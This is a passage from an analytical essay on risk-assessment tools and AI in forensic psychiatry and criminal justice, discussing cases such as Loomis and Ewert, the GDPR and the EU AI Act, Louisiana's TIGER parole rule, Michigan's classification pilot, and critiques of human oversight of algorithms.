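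Hogan and colleagues responded that successful prevention can distort a model that learns from outcomes. If a hospital treats a patient because the model flagged him, and he never becomes violent, the model may count its warning as a false positive and give less weight to the same signs in the next patient. Spivak and Shepherd replied that this can happen with any tool that researchers recheck on people who were treated because of their scores. They proposed comparing people who were assessed and treated with people who were assessed but not treated. That would be hard to do ethically in a forensic hospital, which cannot withhold treatment from its most dangerous patients for a study, but the hospital could compare two reasonable treatments.

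Hogan and colleagues also worry about informed consent. An evaluator can tell a patient what a checklist covers and how the result might affect him, but she can't explain a model properly if she doesn't know which parts of his record it uses. Spivak and Shepherd answer that clinicians' reasoning is opaque too, but this is only partly convincing. A clinician may not know exactly how she reached her opinion, but she can say which records she read and which topics she will ask about.

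Hogan and colleagues recommend factors with a clear psychological meaning, such as attitudes that condone violence, because a model that finds its own factors might pick up proxies for race. Spivak and Shepherd object that the people who rate such attitudes may also be biased. They are right that a plausible factor can still be unfair, though it is easier to question than an unexplained pattern in the data.

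Spivak and Shepherd make the better case about the tools of 2021, and Hogan and colleagues themselves say that many of the problems also affect older methods. The two groups disagree largely about whether AI would make those problems worse. LLMs have since added a new problem, because they can invent a conviction or write a persuasive account of a patient that leaves out the most important fact. A points table can't do either, although a clerk can enter the wrong number of convictions in it.

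### What an expert may delegate

Invented and missing facts matter most in reports that psychiatrists write for courts. In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026), Hudon, a psychiatrist in Montreal, recommends "AI around the report". Under this approach, an expert may use AI to organise and index documents, build a chronology, transcribe interviews, summarise records or polish the wording of an opinion she has already formed. She should not use it to assess whether someone is credible or faking symptoms, draw conclusions about risk, or shape the final opinion.

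Hudon gives two kinds of reason. The first is that there is too little evidence that LLMs can do this reasoning well, which could change as models improve. The second, which would remain even if they became very good, is that a court relies on an expert because she can explain how she got from the facts to her conclusion, defend it under cross-examination and answer for it professionally. According to Hudon, 2026 guidance from the Academy of Experts, a body for expert witnesses, treats AI-written analysis or opinion as an extreme risk and says that having AI write a whole report clearly violates an expert's duties.

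The line between clerical work and reasoning is less clear than Hudon suggests, because a summary can shape an expert's opinion. In studies that Hudon reviews, GPT-4 left out at least one relevant item in 47% of clinical summaries. When writing accounts of hospital stays, GPT-4 Turbo invented fewer things than doctors did but left out about twice as many. Of 100 summaries by the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 contained an invention and 25 an omission. If a summary omits that the patient had stopped taking his medication before the assault, an expert who reasons well may still reach the wrong conclusion.

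Hudon recommends linking every statement in a summary to its source and having the expert check each one. This would catch most invented facts but not omissions, which the expert can find only by reading the file. Doing so uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

It would be safer for the expert to read the file and draft her opinion before asking an LLM to look for facts she has overlooked or that count against her view. Because she has already read the file, she is no worse off than without the model if it misses something, and she can check the file for anything it may have invented. This saves less time, but still makes use of the model's speed.

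## How law and institutions divide the decision

A court cannot cross-examine a risk score as it can an expert witness about how she reached her opinion. When a judge or prison official uses a score, the law therefore has to settle who makes the decision and who is responsible for it.

Naming a person as the decider isn't enough. She needs time to consider the case, information about both the person and the tool, and the authority to depart from the score. She also needs to give reasons that someone else can check. Legal systems differ in how many of these they provide:

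| Setting | Who makes the final decision | Can that person depart from the score? | What explanation is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing in Wisconsin | The judge | Yes | Reasons for the sentence besides the score |
| High-risk tools under the EU's AI Act, from December 2027 | The agency, with a trained person overseeing the tool | Yes | The tool's role in the decision, if the person affected asks |
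| Parole in Louisiana, for prisoners scored above low risk | Nobody, because the law bars a hearing | No | The score is enough |
| Security levels in Michigan's pilot | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

None of these rules guarantees the decider a minimum amount of time.

### *State v. Loomis* and the limits of a warning

The best-known American case on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment.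 Loomis received sentences totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the tool's accuracy, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. Its scores were based on group data, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. It also used his sex as a factor.

The court rejected all three complaints. On accuracy, it pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 recorded answers about his history, such as his 12 previous arrests. This answers the complaint only in part, because he could have corrected a wrong number of arrests but, without the weights, could not have shown how much the mistake had raised his score. On individual sentencing, the court held that group data would be a problem only if the score determined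 the sentence. On sex, it accepted that scores would be inaccurate for both men and women if the tool left out the difference in their reoffending. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether the use of sex violated equal protection.

The court then barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it is not the determining factor. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence without the score.

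These limits are hard to keep apart. A judge who decides that a man cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score that informs the judgment about supervision also affects the decision to imprison. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But considering a score is pointless unless it can sometimes change the decision, and a score that a judge merely considers can settle the case when the other reasons leave her undecided.

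The court's main safeguard was a written warning. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must tell the judge that:

- the developer keeps the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin; and
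- the tool was designed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Loomis's case already provided some evidence that such warnings do not work. His report had stated that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in determining the sentence, and the judge listed the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation.

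The Supreme Court of Wisconsin nevertheless concluded that the trial judge had given the score little or no weight, because he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The judge may have been right, since the record contained other reasons for the sentence, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was defending a decision he had already made. A court would have better evidence if judges wrote down a provisional sentence before they saw the score.

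The warnings are also too vague to act on. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as an 8 or a 6. It would be more useful to know how many of every 100 Wisconsin defendants with that score had reoffended, but the state didn't have that figure because it had not validated the tool on its own population. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS on the condition that they were told about the missing validation.

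Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court did not understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. A trial judge with a full list of hearings is unlikely to get a better explanation than the state's highest court did.

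### Canada's duty to check the tool

Two years later, Canada's highest court responded to missing validation by placing a duty on the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner, is Métis, a member of one of Canada's recognised Indigenous peoples. He challenged five actuarial tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess the risk of reoffending and violence. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences from prison.

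In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Correctional Service of Canada had breached its duty under the federal prisons statute to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had used risk assessment tools on Indigenous prisoners without establishing that the tools worked for them.

Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased. This matters in practice because the prison service has access to thousands of prisoners' scores and outcomes, while a prisoner does not. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), the 7–2 ruling effectively meant that the service must ensure the tools are free of cultural bias or stop using them. The majority also rejected the assumption that treating all offenders the same way treats them fairly.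 This directly challenges the equal-treatment argument for rules, because a formula can be applied identically to everyone and still be accurate for only some of them.

Checking a tool's accuracy for a small group takes a lot of data. Suppose the service follows 100 Indigenous men to whom a tool gives a 30% risk. Even if the tool is perfectly calibrated for them, chance could easily produce from 21 to 39 reoffenders, so the study would reliably detect only large errors. With 1,000 men, the margin shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 3.

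The ruling also leaves open what should replace a tool that fails. If the service goes back to unaided opinion, it will rely on assessors whose accuracy with Indigenous prisoners is just as uncertain. The service ought to have the same duty to check their accuracy, though this is harder when they don't record a clear estimate of risk.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it.

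Because of the word "solely", an agency could easily avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

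This conclusion depended on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case: a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). For risk assessment, the equivalent question is how often officials follow the score, though frequent agreement, as with OxRec, does not prove that the score changed their decisions.

The SCHUFA ruling concerned only the GDPR, while a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers most use of personal data by police, prisons and criminal courts. Article 11 of the directive contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions and allows exceptions only under a law that gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A court could apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to that article. A European country that wanted to copy Louisiana's parole law would then have to give a prisoner with a moderate score some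 way to get a person to look at the case.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits. The Act's introductory text gives examples of such characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

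The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. Police who have a witness and camera footage could use software to help assess a suspect, but not to pick out a man whom nobody has reason to suspect.

The exception fits investigations better than parole, since a parole board is asking what a prisoner will do next. But the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality. The Act classifies law enforcement tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis as "high-risk", and agencies may use them if they meet certain duties. A score that a probation officer combines with an interview and the case file probably falls into this category. If the officer merely copies the score into her report, the argument that it was only part of the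 assessment is much weaker.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or override a result. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties improve considerably on the Wisconsin warnings, because the tool must be understandable and the overseer must have real power. They would also have addressed part of the problem with OxRec, whose users could depart from the score but could not see how much each factor counted.

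An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for this kind of tool. The ban on predictions based solely on profiling already applies.

A more basic question is whether a tool counts as AI at all, which has been disputed in the Netherlands in the case of OxRec. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. The argument for including OxRec is that researchers derived its weights from data on Swedish prisoners, and its output is a prediction about a person. The argument against is that the software officers use only applies a fixed formula, which anyone could work through with a calculator. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some uses of long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, from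 the definition.

Whether OxRec counts as AI would determine whether Article 14 ever applies to it, but makes no difference to the person assessed. If a programmer swaps two formulas, that person's risk score is wrong whether or not the formulas are too simple to be AI. A legislature could avoid the dispute by applying the duties to any score that affects someone's liberty, however the software calculates it.

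In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, issued a recommendation on the use of artificial intelligence and "related digital technologies" in prisons and probation. The broader wording makes it harder to treat a simple formula as outside its scope. It recommends that such technology assist staff without replacing them, and that people be able to get a human review of decisions that affect their rights. Governments are not legally bound to follow it, so its effect depends on whether they write it into their own rules.

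### Louisiana, where the score comes before the hearing

Louisiana is the only US state that uses a risk score to bar people from parole automatically. A 2024 law abolished parole for anyone convicted after 1 August of that year. Prisoners convicted earlier now need a low-risk TIGER score and three years without a disciplinary offence before the parole board can consider them, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026).

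One of the creators of TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) told ProPublica that it was meant to help prison officials decide which classes or counselling someone needed. According to Route Fifty (2025), it grew out of a federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations.

Prisoners' lawyers once used the scores to argue for release. Louisiana State University describes the case of Andrew Hundley, who had received life without parole for a murder he committed at 15. In 2016, after 19 years in prison, he became the first such prisoner in the state to be released on parole, helped by a low TIGER score calculated for his hearing. The parole board weighed the score along with what he had done in prison.

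Under the 2024 law, a moderate score prevents that hearing. Old parole violations affected Calvin Alexander's score. After a drug conviction in 1994, he had broken his parole conditions by drinking and staying out after curfew. A board could have considered how relevant these violations still were to assessing a nearly blind man three decades later, but the law gives nobody the authority to do so.

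The number of people paroled fell from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 185 in his first two years. The score requirement cannot explain all of the drop. The board held 1,785 hearings in the earlier period and 714 in the later one, and releases fell from about 48% of hearings to 26%. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so roughly three-quarters of the drop comes from fewer hearings and the rest from a lower release rate. The stricter disciplinary rule also reduced the number of hearings, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members.

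A moderate or high score bars a person from parole in Louisiana but does not always prevent release. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a new programme for people whose scores bar them from parole but whom the state must soon release under its good-time rules. The board reviews each person's needs and risks to decide whether particular conditions of supervision might help. It can therefore assess these people individually when it sets the conditions of their release, but not when it decides whether to grant parole. ProPublica also reported that the low-risk requirement did not apply at hearings on parole for deportation.

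Supporters of the law could answer that later release still prevents some crime and that a deported prisoner is no longer a danger in Louisiana, but neither point is a reason to stop a prisoner from contesting his score. The state could keep TIGER and let him contest the score by sending it to the board as evidence. The state may also have a financial reason to reconsider. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, cite a forecast that the rollback of parole as a whole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons.

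### Michigan, where the rules are still unknown

The Michigan Department of Corrections (MDOC) plans to begin testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. The pilot will take place in selected men's prisons, according to the department's announcement, which Mathews (2026) reproduces in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, helped develop the system.

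A prisoner's security level affects most aspects of life in prison, though not the length of the sentence. Michigan has four levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. FOX 2's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* describes Level I as allowing the most movement and activities, with a focus on preparing for release, and Level V as closely supervised, with the most restricted movement. Prisoners at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education. Rating a prisoner too high could therefore deny them courses that would help after release, but staff and other prisoners could be in danger if the rating is too low.

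The new system will use continually updated data, whereas the present one uses information collected at scheduled intervals. This could help a prisoner whose behaviour has improved, and it addresses one of the main objections to TIGER. But an unproven report of a fight could also raise his level before he has a chance to dispute it.

The department expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the announcement does not explain how the figure was calculated. If the present system predicts correctly for 60% of prisoners, a 30% improvement could mean predicting correctly for 78% (60 × 1.3), or making 30% fewer errors, which would raise the figure only to 72%. The 30% could also refer to another measure, such as the AUC.

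The announcement also leaves out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the department will check for bias. It isn't clear whether the tool is AI. News reports call it AI, and Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, but the department refers only to "evidence-based and historical data". As with OxRec, the label matters less than whether a prisoner can learn why his level changed and ask someone to reconsider it.

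Testing the system in a few prisons first is sensible, but the results will be hard to interpret. If the tool rates a man Level V and he attacks nobody, the rating may have been wrong, or the close supervision may have worked. The department is also adding 870 high-security beds, which could reduce violence whether or not the new ratings are better. The department would learn more if it randomly assigned some prisoners to the old or new classification, at least where both would be safe, and published in advance what result would lead it to abandon the tool.

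### Whether human oversight excuses a bad tool

Most of these legal answers depend on a person who can catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues against relying on such a person. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". He concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

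His second argument is that oversight rules can make matters worse by legitimising tools that agencies should not use. Promising that a human will make the final decision makes an unreliable tool seem acceptable and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the developer to the official who failed to notice them. *Loomis* fits this pattern. The court allowed judges to use a secret formula that had no Wisconsin validation study, largely because a judge would remain in charge.

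Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using any algorithm for the decision and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the tool as the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and could reject the tool.

People do sometimes catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow incorrect scores, and the Dane County judge made better bail decisions than the PSA would have made alone. Both examples are consistent with Green's position, since he asks only that an agency produce such evidence before relying on human oversight. In other courts, most judges' overrides did no better than chance, which suggests that many agencies could not produce it.

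A better reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A parole board also hears the prisoner, considers mercy and is accountable for the result, and it can do all this even if it is bad at spotting faulty scores. Green's argument shows that a hearing cannot replace testing the tool. It does not support Louisiana's approach, which uses an algorithm built for another purpose and provides no hearing.

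The criticism only partly applies to the AI Act because human oversight is just one of the duties it imposes. Developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and meet accuracy standards. But these duties come too late for tools already in use, and developers often assess their own compliance.

The United States has no comparable national law, so agencies there depend more on voluntary guidance. The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organisation, published a decision framework on AI for them in 2026. Such guidance answers Green's objection only if agencies apply it before they buy a tool, and if some of them decide not to buy. An agency that applies it after signing the contract has strong reasons to find no problems.

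Institutional oversight can also fail. A legislature can publicly approve a bad tool, as Louisiana's did, and an inspectorate may intervene years late. Still, an inspectorate, not the officers using the software, found the swapped formulas in the Netherlands. An outside body would protect prisoners from such errors far better than another warning to the officer, if it had access to the formula, a duty to recheck it after every change and the power to suspend it.
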